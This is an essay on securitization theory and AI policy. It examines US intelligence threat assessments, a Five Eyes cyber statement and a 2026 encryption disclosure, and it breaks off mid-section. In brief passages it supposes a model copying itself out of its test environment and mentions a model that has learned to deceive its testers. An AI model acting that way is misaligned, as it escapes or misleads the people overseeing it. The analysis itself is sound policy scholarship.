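# Whether treating AI risk as an intelligence matter securitizes it and feeds an arms race

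## Securitization theory and the question it raises about AI

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, meaning actions outside ordinary politics such as secrecy, emergency powers or crash programmes. International relations scholars in Copenhagen developed the idea as the Cold War ended, and others have since applied it to migration, epidemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. Governments that want to know how dangerous frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) might become can ask their intelligence agencies. Critics of this approach fear that the agencies will frame the danger as a contest with a foreign rival, and that the contest will crowd out cooperation on safety. Defenders think catastrophic risks need the money and attention that intelligence agencies can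 bring.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Most people who wrote about security in the 1980s assumed that it exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is better. Wæver rejected both assumptions in his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*. He treated "security" as a speech act, a term from the philosophy of language for an utterance that does something, such as promising or naming a ship, instead of describing something. An official who calls a development a security problem moves it into a special area and claims a right to use whatever means will block it. Wæver warned that people in power can always try this on an issue they would like to control.

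In 1995 Ole Wæver still wrote as if a declaration by the elite were enough to make something a security issue. In *Security* (1998), he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its full form, in which the declaration can fail. Baele and Thomson set out the sequence in their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*. A securitizing actor (a political leader, bureaucracy, lobbyist or pressure group) declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object. The referent object is whatever the actor says needs protection, such as a state or a civilization. This declaration is a securitizing move. It succeeds only if its audience accepts both the description of the threat and the extraordinary measures against it, and that depends partly on the actor's standing and on the circumstances.

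*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) mentions a case that illustrates the parts of the theory. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up work on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The commission is the actor, the United States is the referent object and Congress is the audience. The recommendation alone is only a securitizing move. It becomes securitization if Congress comes to believe that national survival is at stake and funds the programme for that reason.

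Securitization theorists study how people come to accept something as a threat, and they leave the question of whether it is real to others. So even if Washington has securitized AI, the technology may still be dangerous, and evidence that frontier models are dangerous would not settle whether a security agency should handle them. Copenhagen School theorists think security treatment leaves less room for political argument, so they favour desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. For AI, that might look like the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug makers and airlines follow similar rules. A government would also be desecuritizing AI if it closed a secret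 testing programme and gave the work to a civilian regulator, with published rules and the usual disputes over cost.

Later scholars have found the 1998 version too neat, and some of their criticisms matter when intelligence agencies are involved. Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* drops the requirement that an audience approve. On Floyd's account, a securitization succeeds when an actor identifies a threat, a relevant agent then changes its behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to that threat. This is useful where documents are secret, since the public never gets the chance to accept or reject a classified warning. The audience test can still apply if "audience" means the officials able to act on the document, and it is worth keeping because it allows for a leader who reads an alarming assessment and does nothing. Baele and Thomson also describe work on securitization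 without speech, through routine practices such as linking databases or setting up specialist institutions. A new intelligence unit that watches foreign AI laboratories might securitize AI in this way before any politician describes it as a threat to survival.

### Nation or humanity, threat or risk

Securitization theory was built around the state, so it is an awkward fit for a danger to everyone. Wæver wrote in 1995 that "the concept of security refers to the state", and that there was no tradition of thinking about it in other terms. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), he and Buzan addressed this gap, calling securitization above the level of the nation macrosecuritization. In the AI debate, the referent object at that level is humanity. The clearest example is the one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that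 set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also expects enormously powerful AI, but in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* he wants to protect the "free world" instead, and he stresses the danger from China.

Buzan and Wæver thought the national version would usually come more easily. States can readily cast one another as threats, while an actor who speaks for humanity struggles to find an audience. The political scientist Nathan Sears gives a similar explanation for why past attempts failed. The two levels do not always conflict. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears AI-assisted biological weapons and makes its own developers build in safeguards. The state acts to protect itself but makes everyone else safer too. They conclude that the choice of referent object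 matters less than how the actor frames the danger and which measures follow.

The distinction between threat-based and risk-based framing goes back to Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, an article on climate politics. Corry calls direct causes of harm threats and the conditions that make harm possible risks. Threat-based framing describes a danger as an adversary or a direct harm to defeat urgently, with exceptional measures. Risk-based framing describes it as conditions that make harm possible and call for precaution and continuing management.

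Suppose analysts learn that a model in a Chinese laboratory copied itself out of its test environment. In a threat-based report, they would conclude that China is close to a dangerous capability and that the United States must get there first or stop it. In a risk-based report on the same event, they would examine what about the model's training and supervision let it happen, and whether American laboratories work under the same conditions. Both reports could be accurate, but they would lead readers to act quite differently.

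Real texts are harder to sort than this. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the Biden order as risk-based and national. They class the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, as risk-based with humanity as the referent object. They call the Center for AI Safety's sentence threat-based, which seems doubtful because it mentions no enemy and no particular measure, only that the risk should be a priority.

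Scholars also disagree about whether risk-based framing is securitization. Corry says it is something separate, with its own advantages and dangers. Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, treat it as one of two types of securitization. Their study of Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands found governments practising the risk-oriented type while presenting it as "business as usual". For AI, the label matters less than the practical difference between the two kinds of framing, because critics fear the threat-based kind. But risk-based framing can also do harm. Corry discusses writers who worry that talk of risk makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to hypothetical dangers. Governments would be tempted to justify such measures by citing loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct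 or stop an AI system, since no government could ever announce that the risk had gone.

### What an intelligence assessment is

An intelligence assessment is a judgement by government analysts, often partly secret, about a danger or another state's abilities and intentions. In the United States the most authoritative kind is the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written judgement by the intelligence agencies on a single question. The president and senior officials read it, and the intelligence committees of Congress usually do too. The agencies also send Congress a public report, the Annual Threat Assessment, each year on threats to the country. Analysts state how likely they think something is and how confident they are, and an agency that disagrees with a joint estimate can put its dissent in the text.

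Intelligence agencies, regulators and scientific panels may study the same danger, but they get their evidence differently. Intelligence analysts use intercepted messages, human agents and satellite images as well as public material, so outsiders cannot check many of their conclusions. A regulator can order a company to hand over its test results, and the company can dispute the regulator's findings in court. Scientific reviews such as the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, rely mainly on open research and list their references.

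The mandate differs as well, and this is probably the critics' strongest argument. American law defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions and activities of foreign governments, organisations and persons. That definition covers a dangerous model in Hangzhou but mostly excludes the same model in San Francisco, unless a foreign government tries to steal it. An agency could therefore be careful about every fact and still give its readers the impression that AI danger comes from abroad, because that is where it looks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found more threat language in the texts of American national security bodies than in those of ordinary executive departments.

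An intelligence service works first for the head of government, who has to decide what to do about other states. A regulator writes for the firms it oversees, the courts and the public, and a scientist writes for other scientists. American intelligence analysts are not supposed to recommend policy, which complicates any claim that they are securitizing actors. They might estimate only that a rival will probably reach some capability by a certain year. The securitizing move may come later, when a politician quotes the estimate and demands exceptional measures.

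### Whether AI competition is an arms race

Critics usually say that this feeds an "arms race", but the term is disputed. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that no such race exists. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more nations with comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies simultaneously raise military spending at abnormal rates because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a standard example.

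Scharre accepts that the United States and China may meet the conditions about rivalry and capability, but he argues that spending on AI does not meet the test. Bloomberg Government estimated that the US defence budget for fiscal year 2020 included $5 billion for AI research and development, about 0.7 percent of the total, and Scharre later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1 percent. He also objects that AI is not a weapon but a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though it could include one in military applications.

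In applying the budget test, however, Scharre leaves out private spending, which is much larger, arguing that most of it does not go into weapons. That is reasonable for warehouse robots but less clearly so for frontier models. A company can train a frontier model with private money for ordinary customers, and an army or spy agency can then use it, so nobody can say when the money is spent whether the spending is military.

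Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, dispute the word "race" because AI has no finish line. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but they argue that a lead in AI brings only a temporary advantage because the knowledge spreads. Their best example is o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last, as in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making equipment, where the advantage depends on factories and tacit skill, and that an AI able to improve itself might give its owner a durable lead. They doubt that it would, since they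 expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, but much of their case depends on this forecast.

Even if they are right that nobody can win, there may still be a race. Wallace's definition doesn't require a finish line. Britain and Germany could keep building battleships with no end in sight, which was part of the problem.

Scharre, like Arbel and Tokson, thinks the worry remains even without the word. The first problem is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) notes that the second state cannot know whether the first is acting defensively or offensively. In Scharre's example, one army lets machines decide faster than people can, and its opponents may feel they have to do the same, until no side controls the fighting very well. Automated trading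 has produced something similar in financial markets, where a regulator can halt trading, but states have no regulator above them.

The remaining danger is haste. In an essay excerpted by CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, Scharre wrote that the perception of a race could push every country to deploy unsafe systems. His later article offers the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft, as a precedent for cutting corners. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 service members. The case is good evidence that haste can be deadly but weaker evidence about rivalry, since the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. Arbel and Tokson offer more relevant evidence, quoting Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, to the effect that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly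 aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals do not quite match those of the people in charge of it. Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race can bring one about, because each government sees the other's investment as proof of a race.

### The critics' claim and the defenders' reply

With "arms race" understood in this looser sense, the critics' claim comes apart into four links, each of which could hold or fail:

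1. An intelligence assessment frames frontier AI as a rival's threat.
2. Policymakers accept this and take exceptional measures, such as secrecy, a crash programme or help for a national champion (a company that a government favours in the belief that it serves the nation against foreign rivals).
3. The rival sees the measures and responds in kind.
4. Cooperation on safety shrinks, because neither side will share what it knows or slow down.

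If each of the four links had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have about a one in four chance. The later links can also happen without the first. Arbel and Tokson find race talk in the White House's AI Action Plan, in both parties in Congress and among technology lobbyists, and none of these people needed a secret estimate to start. So the critics have to show that intelligence assessments make rivalry worse than it would otherwise have been, not just that it is growing.

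Defenders of intelligence involvement say it brings money, access to hidden information and official seriousness to catastrophic risks that governments would otherwise neglect. They add that analysts who study a rival closely can find it weaker or more cautious than politicians suppose, and so correct an exaggerated fear.

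## What published intelligence assessments say about AI

The first step in the critics' argument, that intelligence agencies frame AI as a threat from a rival, is the easiest to check because the American agencies publish some of their views every spring in the Annual Threat Assessment. The assessment does include this framing, but in milder language than critics might expect. It also includes a warning about human control that is unrelated to any rival.

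### The March 2026 assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the American intelligence agencies and publishes the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* on their behalf. The 2026 assessment has a separate section on AI, which takes up about one page of more than thirty and contains 15 sentences, or roughly 370 words.

Six of those sentences, with almost 40 percent of the words, concern competition between countries. The analysts write that keeping the lead gives the United States "first-mover advantage", and that other powers' progress is challenging its economic competitiveness and national security advantages. They call China "the most capable competitor" and say it aims to take the lead by 2030, helped by its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. Two sentences, with about 11 percent of the words, concern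 hazards that exist whichever country leads. The analysts write in one that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and in the other they want engineers to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before military and intelligence uses spread. The remaining seven sentences explain what AI is, how armies and analysts use it, and why it needs advanced chips.

Sorting sentences this way takes some judgement. One of the six is about countries wanting to make their own chips, which someone else might classify as economics. Even then, rivalry would take up more than twice as much of the section as shared hazard.

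The analysts also give more detail about China, including a date, a goal and a list of strengths, than about human control. They cover human control in one general sentence, without explaining how people might lose control, how likely that is or who should prevent it. But the sentence names no country, so it applies to a laboratory in California as much as to one in Hangzhou. It is also about as close as the analysts come in this section to telling readers what to do, which is odd, since they normally leave recommendations to others.

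The claim about first-mover advantage deserves more suspicion than its wording suggests. The analysts offer no evidence against Arbel and Tokson's view that a lead in AI is usually temporary, and they don't say how confident they are. They often use "probably" and "almost certainly" elsewhere in the report, as intelligence analysts do, but not in the AI section.

The section falls well short of the definition of securitization, because it contains no claim that AI threatens national survival and no call for exceptional measures. AI isn't among the analysts' top concerns for the American homeland, which are organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction. The foreword also warns against thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States. The critics are right that the agencies frame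 AI mainly as a contest, but that framing alone doesn't securitize it. The text might still help someone else do so, because a politician who wants a crash programme can quote "first-mover advantage" with the agencies' authority behind it.

The analysts also come close to describing an arms race. They write that America's lead is driving other powers to build competitive AI industries of their own. In the chapter on space they go further and use the term "security dilemma" for the effect of better American satellites, which they expect to push competitors towards new weapons. They don't apply the term to AI, although the reaction they describe is similar, and they don't say that this reaction might be a reason for restraint or talks. They accept that rivals can cooperate, and cite the agreement that the American and Chinese presidents reached in Busan in October 2025, but they don't mention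 AI safety as a possible subject for cooperation.

### What changed from 2024 to 2026

The earlier editions show that the way the report frames AI depends heavily on its layout. In ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024), AI shares a section on "Disruptive Technology" with biotechnology. The section opens by warning that the two technologies are spreading so fast that companies and governments struggle to shape norms on civil liberties, privacy and ethics. It then lists unintended consequences, including deepfakes, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. This is close to Corry's risk-based framing, because the danger comes from conditions that nobody in particular controls.

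The analysts also discuss rivals at length in the same section. They call Chinese companies world leaders in image recognition and mass surveillance, and report that Russia is making deepfakes and developing the ability to fool experts. They also expect AI to have huge economic effects for both "winners and followers". In the foreword, they mention shared problems that need cooperative solutions, but they describe AI as something that authoritarian states exploit in their competition with democracies.

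A year later, ODNI no longer listed AI among the shared problems. It organized the 2025 edition by perpetrator, with criminals and terrorists first, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That leaves no obvious place for a danger without a perpetrator, such as a model that its own developers fail to control. AI appears instead as something that particular countries use. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) judges that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. It says China's army probably plans to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to create fake news and imitate people. It also describes pro-China accounts that used AI-generated news anchors in 2024 to stir up arguments about immigration and abortion. As for Russia, Defense One's *US intelligence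 elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points to the 2025 edition's discussion of battlefield AI, especially against drones.

The agencies haven't moved steadily towards threat-based framing, although the 2025 edition read alone would seem to prove the critics' case. They named a range of misuses in 2024, concentrated on foreign states in 2025, and returned in 2026 to a mixture in which national leadership takes up the most room. That year ODNI also went back to arranging most of the report by type of threat and by region, and gave AI its own section. That section contains the sentence on human control, and nothing like it appears in the 2024 section on disruptive technology or the 2025 pages on Chinese technology.

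Later assessments left out some of the AI dangers that earlier ones covered. Defense One noted that the 2026 report and the accompanying Senate hearing had no meaningful mention of AI in election interference or disinformation. At the 2024 hearing, the directors of national intelligence and of the CIA had both raised AI-generated propaganda. Chemical weapons also disappeared from the discussion of AI, and the 2026 report discusses new biological threats without mentioning AI. Its chapter on cyberattacks doesn't mention AI either, but at the 2026 hearing Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told senators about an August 2025 operation in which extortionists used "an AI tool" against governments, health services and religious institutions.

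The assessments also differ in whether they mention China's proposals for governing AI, which matters for cooperation. In both 2024 and 2025, the analysts describe these proposals as a way to win international support for China's vision. That may well be correct, but it means Congress reads about the one Chinese initiative on AI rules in these passages only as a bid for influence, with no assessment of whether any of it might be useful. The 2026 section on AI leaves governance proposals out.

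### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

Three months after that report, on 22 June 2026, six officials from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes signed a very different document, a joint warning about frontier AI. The Five Eyes are an intelligence-sharing group made up of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Five of the six officials work within signals-intelligence agencies, which intercept communications, and the sixth heads America's civilian cyber security agency. The chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was one of the six, so the warning is the British position too.

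The NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, published the full text as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). It addresses company boards and executives, including those of technology vendors, and names cyberattack as the danger. The officials write that AI makes attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, opens them to less skilled attackers, and shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. They expect frontier models to exceed what industry is prepared for within months, not years. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI Preparedness* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the problem more specifically, saying that frontier AI can "identify and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale".

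After such a beginning, the requests are surprisingly ordinary. The officials want companies to do five things:

1. Disconnect systems that don't need to be online.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old software that no longer gets support.
4. Limit who can reach critical systems.
5. Practise for a breach before it happens.

They admit that these steps "are not new". They also want companies to use AI to defend themselves, for example by finding flaws earlier and spotting unusual behaviour on a network.

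The urgency is typical of threat-based framing. The title of the Australian government's copy of Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) includes the phrase "why leaders must act now". But urgency is only one part of that framing. The agencies mention "adversaries" without naming a country, and they ask for better maintenance instead of secrecy or emergency powers. They accept that breaches will happen and want companies to be able to recover, which is how people usually talk about a risk they have to live with.

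This is good evidence against a strong version of the critics' claim, that intelligence agencies can't discuss AI without turning it into a race. These measures are also mostly defensive, and China has little reason to feel less safe because a hospital updates its software faster.

But the statement covers only a small part of the AI problem, and doesn't mention loss of control or biological weapons. The officials ask nothing of governments, and they don't ask AI developers to test models more carefully or release them more slowly. They treat the speed of frontier AI as a fact that everyone else must adapt to. The document is more like a public safety notice from people who have seen the evidence than an intelligence assessment in the strict sense, because it includes no evidence, stated probabilities or dissent.

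### Klippenstein's case that the agencies are calm

In September 2026 the American journalist Klippenstein made almost the opposite complaint to the critics'. *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (Klippenstein, 2026) argues that nearly everyone in the AI debate has a vested interest. The big laboratories would gain from licensing rules that smaller competitors can't afford, while prominent sceptics have a stake in the freely available models that such rules would hurt. Klippenstein thinks the intelligence agencies give the most reasonable account of the real dangers. They treat AI as magnifying existing threats, and they don't predict human extinction or a machine uprising.

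The evidence comes mainly from the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment. Klippenstein quotes the two sentences on control and autonomy and a line in the foreword about the significant effect AI is expected to have on national security, and calls these "the sum total" of what 18 agencies say about the dangers of AI. The article also cites a Department of Homeland Security threat assessment, which mostly covers dangers inside the United States. Its five AI problems are disinformation, cybercrime, extremist recruitment, the spread of chemical and biological knowledge, and tampering with AI systems' safety controls or training data.

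The three quotations are accurate, but they leave out every sentence about rivalry. An analyst who writes that other powers' progress is challenging America's national security advantages surely sees that progress as a danger. The omission is strange because the same article criticises Donald Trump for making AI part of a new cold war with China. Someone defending Trump's view could cite the section that Klippenstein praises for its calm.

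The absence of extinction from the published assessments is also weak evidence that the agencies consider it unlikely. ODNI's analysts concentrate on the most direct and serious threats of the coming year. They could believe there was a 5 percent chance of an AI disaster over the next decade and still leave it out, just as they might leave out an asteroid. They also offer policymakers more information in classified briefings, so outsiders can't tell whether the published assessments reflect everything they think.

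Klippenstein has better support from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, because its researchers directly examined how AI could cause human extinction. They found three plausible paths: engineered pathogens, nuclear war and deliberate changes to the climate. Klippenstein stresses the large practical obstacles to each. In a separate RAND report on global catastrophes, researchers described AI as adding "entropy and chaos" to problems that people already face. RAND is not an intelligence agency, so its findings are weak evidence of how such agencies think.

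If intelligence agencies play down both the risk of extinction from AI and the race with China, they cool the debate, as their defenders hope. In the 2026 text, the agencies show little alarm about AI itself and more about China. Many critics would consider that the worst combination, since it gives governments a reason to hurry and hardly any reason to be careful.

### What word counts can and cannot show

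Three editions of one report and a joint statement are a small sample. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 texts from US government bodies, American scientific and technical organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and the *New York Times*. Each text had to come through an established channel, from someone with enough authority to influence the debate. They found the government documents by searching official websites for material on AI and national security, technological risk or emerging threats, and did not exclude texts that complicated their argument.

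They then used text-analysis software to label passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary". They drew the first codes from securitization theory and added more after an initial reading. They counted how often each code occurred and which ones occurred together. "Security" was the most frequent with 1,367 codings, followed by "risk" with 1,135, far ahead of "threat" with 383 and "adversary" with 255.

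At least in this collection, passages about military AI and passages about catastrophe rarely overlapped. "Militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times but never with "catastrophic". "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times and with "catastrophic" 19 times, but only seven times with "threat" and once with "adversary". One would expect this pattern if different people were thinking about the two problems.

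Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells illustrate the two kinds of framing with President Biden's 2023 executive order and a 2019 interim report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the president and Congress. They also discuss a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares nonpartisan briefings for Congress. The percentages are shares of all codings in each document, and a dash marks a figure they don't report.

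| Document | Militarization | Regulation | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (2023) | 1.60% | 20.32% | – |
| Commission's interim report (2019) | 10.67% | 3.34% | 5.5% |
| Congressional Research Service (2020) | 43.7% | – | 6.21% |

Codings for regulation outnumber those for militarization by almost 13 to 1 in Biden's order, while militarization leads by about 3 to 1 in the commission's report. Two of the coded texts have no security framing at all, including a 2024 speech on AI and sustainable development by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state.

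The third row shows a weakness in the method. A count like this can show what a document is about, but not whether the writer wants a military build-up, opposes one or is only explaining it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the high score for militarization as a sign that the Congressional Research Service concentrates on immediate threats. But its report was a briefing on AI and national security, so it spends much of its length on military uses. It scores four times as high as a commission whose job was to recommend policy for a contest with other countries.

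A passage that warns against an arms race could receive the same codes as one that calls for one. "Control" had 659 codings, but in the AI debate the word can refer to export controls, arms control or human control over a machine, which lead to very different policies. The researchers report no test of whether a second person would have assigned the same codes. They also mention 696 references to China in the commission's report, more than twice the number of "adversary" codings in all 25 texts. Either most of those references weren't hostile, or the figure needs checking. Counting words in a document also can't show whether its audience accepted it.

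A bigger problem for the critics' first link is that none of the texts the article discusses or cites is an intelligence assessment, although it doesn't list all 25 texts in the study. The commission advised on policy, and the Congressional Research Service summarises research. So the study supports the idea that national security bodies use more threat language than other parts of government, but it doesn't directly show that intelligence agencies do.

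### Mandate or administration

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer two explanations for the contrast. The main one is that the institutions have different mandates, since a security commission looks for enemies while a White House writing rules looks for risks to manage. The other is political, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call the evidence for the second explanation inconclusive, partly because one of Trump's orders, on trustworthy AI in federal agencies, reads much like the risk-based texts.

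Their main comparison can't settle the matter, because the two documents differ in both respects. They are also different types of document. An executive order directs departments, so it will contain a lot of regulation whoever signs it. In the four years between the two documents, ChatGPT was released and AI became a subject of ordinary politics.

The intelligence documents allow a somewhat fairer test. The same office produces the Annual Threat Assessment under the same legal requirement every year, while the administration changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The 2024 edition already described China's drive for technological superiority and its work on AI for weapons and surveillance, so politics was probably not the main reason for the focus on rivalry with China. The treatment of other dangers changed more. Civil liberties and privacy dropped out of the AI discussion after 2024,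 and disinformation was gone by 2026. Defense One reports that the Trump administration and its party were dismantling efforts against misinformation during this period. Politics seems to explain these omissions, though the new layout and the rapid progress of AI could explain part of them.

Even under the same administration, agencies with different jobs emphasize different things about AI. American agencies under Trump backed both the March 2026 assessment and the June 2026 statement, but analysts who report to Congress on foreign powers wrote about China and leadership, while officials who protect computer networks wrote about security updates and old software. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the armed forces, put AI first in a list of technologies that are "rapidly transforming the nature of conflict" in its 2025 assessment, quoted in HSToday's *DIA Releases 2025 Worldwide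 Threat Assessment*.

On this evidence, mandate explains the focus on rivalry better than politics does, while politics has more influence over which other dangers are mentioned. The sample is small, and an audience of company directors would have made the June statement more practical in any case. Still, if mandate is the main cause, a change of president would probably not remove the annual report's focus on China, but a different assignment might. Analysts assigned to assess how people could lose control of an AI system, wherever it was built, would have to cover that risk in more than one sentence.

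## How warnings about AI turn into secrecy, state programmes and support for favoured companies

The second step in the critics' argument is that policymakers accept an intelligence warning about AI and respond with exceptional measures, mainly secrecy, crash programmes and help for national champions. In 2025 and 2026 the US government took actions resembling all three. But few of them visibly began with an intelligence assessment, and in the most dramatic case the AI companies warned the government.

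### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. These flaws are mathematical, so they have always been there for anyone able to find them. The companies told the American government promptly and then consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They haven't named the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

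Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand a future quantum computer. The same day, the NSA, the civilian cyber security agency CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

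*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting messages in which even cyber security experts couldn't tell how serious the problem was. Bitcoin plunged and shares in security companies soared. By Saturday an American official was assuring reporters that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people didn't need to hoard food.

The officials and companies made a fairly ordinary request, to speed up an upgrade that was already under way. In June President Trump had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish it, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own by the middle of 2027, several years earlier. Like the Five Eyes statement in June, the request is mostly about urgent maintenance, and it makes no foreign government less safe.

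Rivals are a secondary concern here. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. The companies pointed out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This race argument suits the two companies, which want to continue the research. It may also be correct, since two laboratories had just found such weaknesses independently.

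### What outsiders can check, and when secrecy makes sense

Outsiders can check very little of this. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government won't identify the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain are keeping quiet. As Soghoian understands it, they are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, posted a short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. The statement seemed to address only other research that Anthropic had already published.

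This left well-informed people guessing in public:

- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA wanted removed. He inferred that the secret might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
- Bruce Schneier, a security writer, heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people.
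- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. He advised assuming that both elliptic curves and RSA, the other main method, were affected.
- Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

The NSA's guidance supports some of these guesses better than others. The agency doesn't describe any algorithm as broken, and it suggests large versions of established ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. It would be unlikely to recommend that if it thought RSA had failed at every size. But this is still guesswork, and a hospital's technical staff shouldn't have to infer the agency's views from an official document.

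Anthropic's other research from the same week helps show why some secrecy was sensible here. On 30 November, after showing the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers, it published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Other specialists could then examine the attack, and they judged it interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Publishing that result was unlikely to hurt anyone, but publishing a usable attack on encryption that banks rely on would give thieves a head start.

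Keeping this secret also harms defenders less than usual, because they can adopt the new standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. But with some AI dangers, such as a model that has learned to deceive its testers, other developers would need the details to check their own models for the same problem. A company that kept those details secret would do more to protect its reputation than to protect the public.

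The secrecy about encryption still has drawbacks. Soghoian fears a panicked upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and with important systems failing. The companies haven't said when they will release the details, or whether independent cryptographers have confirmed how serious the weaknesses are, although the group that saw the lattice research could presumably check this in confidence.

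Soghoian also wonders whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses and kept them secret in order to read other people's messages. If so, it could have spared everyone a rushed migration by disclosing them earlier. There is no public evidence that the NSA knew, and only people with access to classified information could say whether it did. A similar dispute in 2014 was also left unresolved. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about and used Heartbleed, a serious flaw in common encryption software, for at least two years. The agency denied it.

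The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. A Senate bill would have the NSA's director evaluate whether the process can identify vulnerabilities in AI. The director would report to Congress, which helps, but the NSA isn't a neutral judge because it gains intelligence from some of the flaws it keeps secret.

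This episode gives the critics only modest support. The companies would have had good reason to withhold their methods even without a rival state, because ordinary criminals could use them. The critics have better evidence in Soghoian's observation that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, became the public's most useful source of technical information while the civilian standards body said almost nothing. Scholars who study securitization through routine practices would notice that shift even though officials spent the week telling people to stay calm.

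### State programmes in plans and bills

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 call for an AI "Manhattan Project" was a far more obvious securitizing move. One test of whether it succeeded is whether Congress has since tried to fund such a programme. The intelligence committees' bills for fiscal year 2027 are a reasonable place to look first, though lawmakers could also put the programme in a defence or energy bill.

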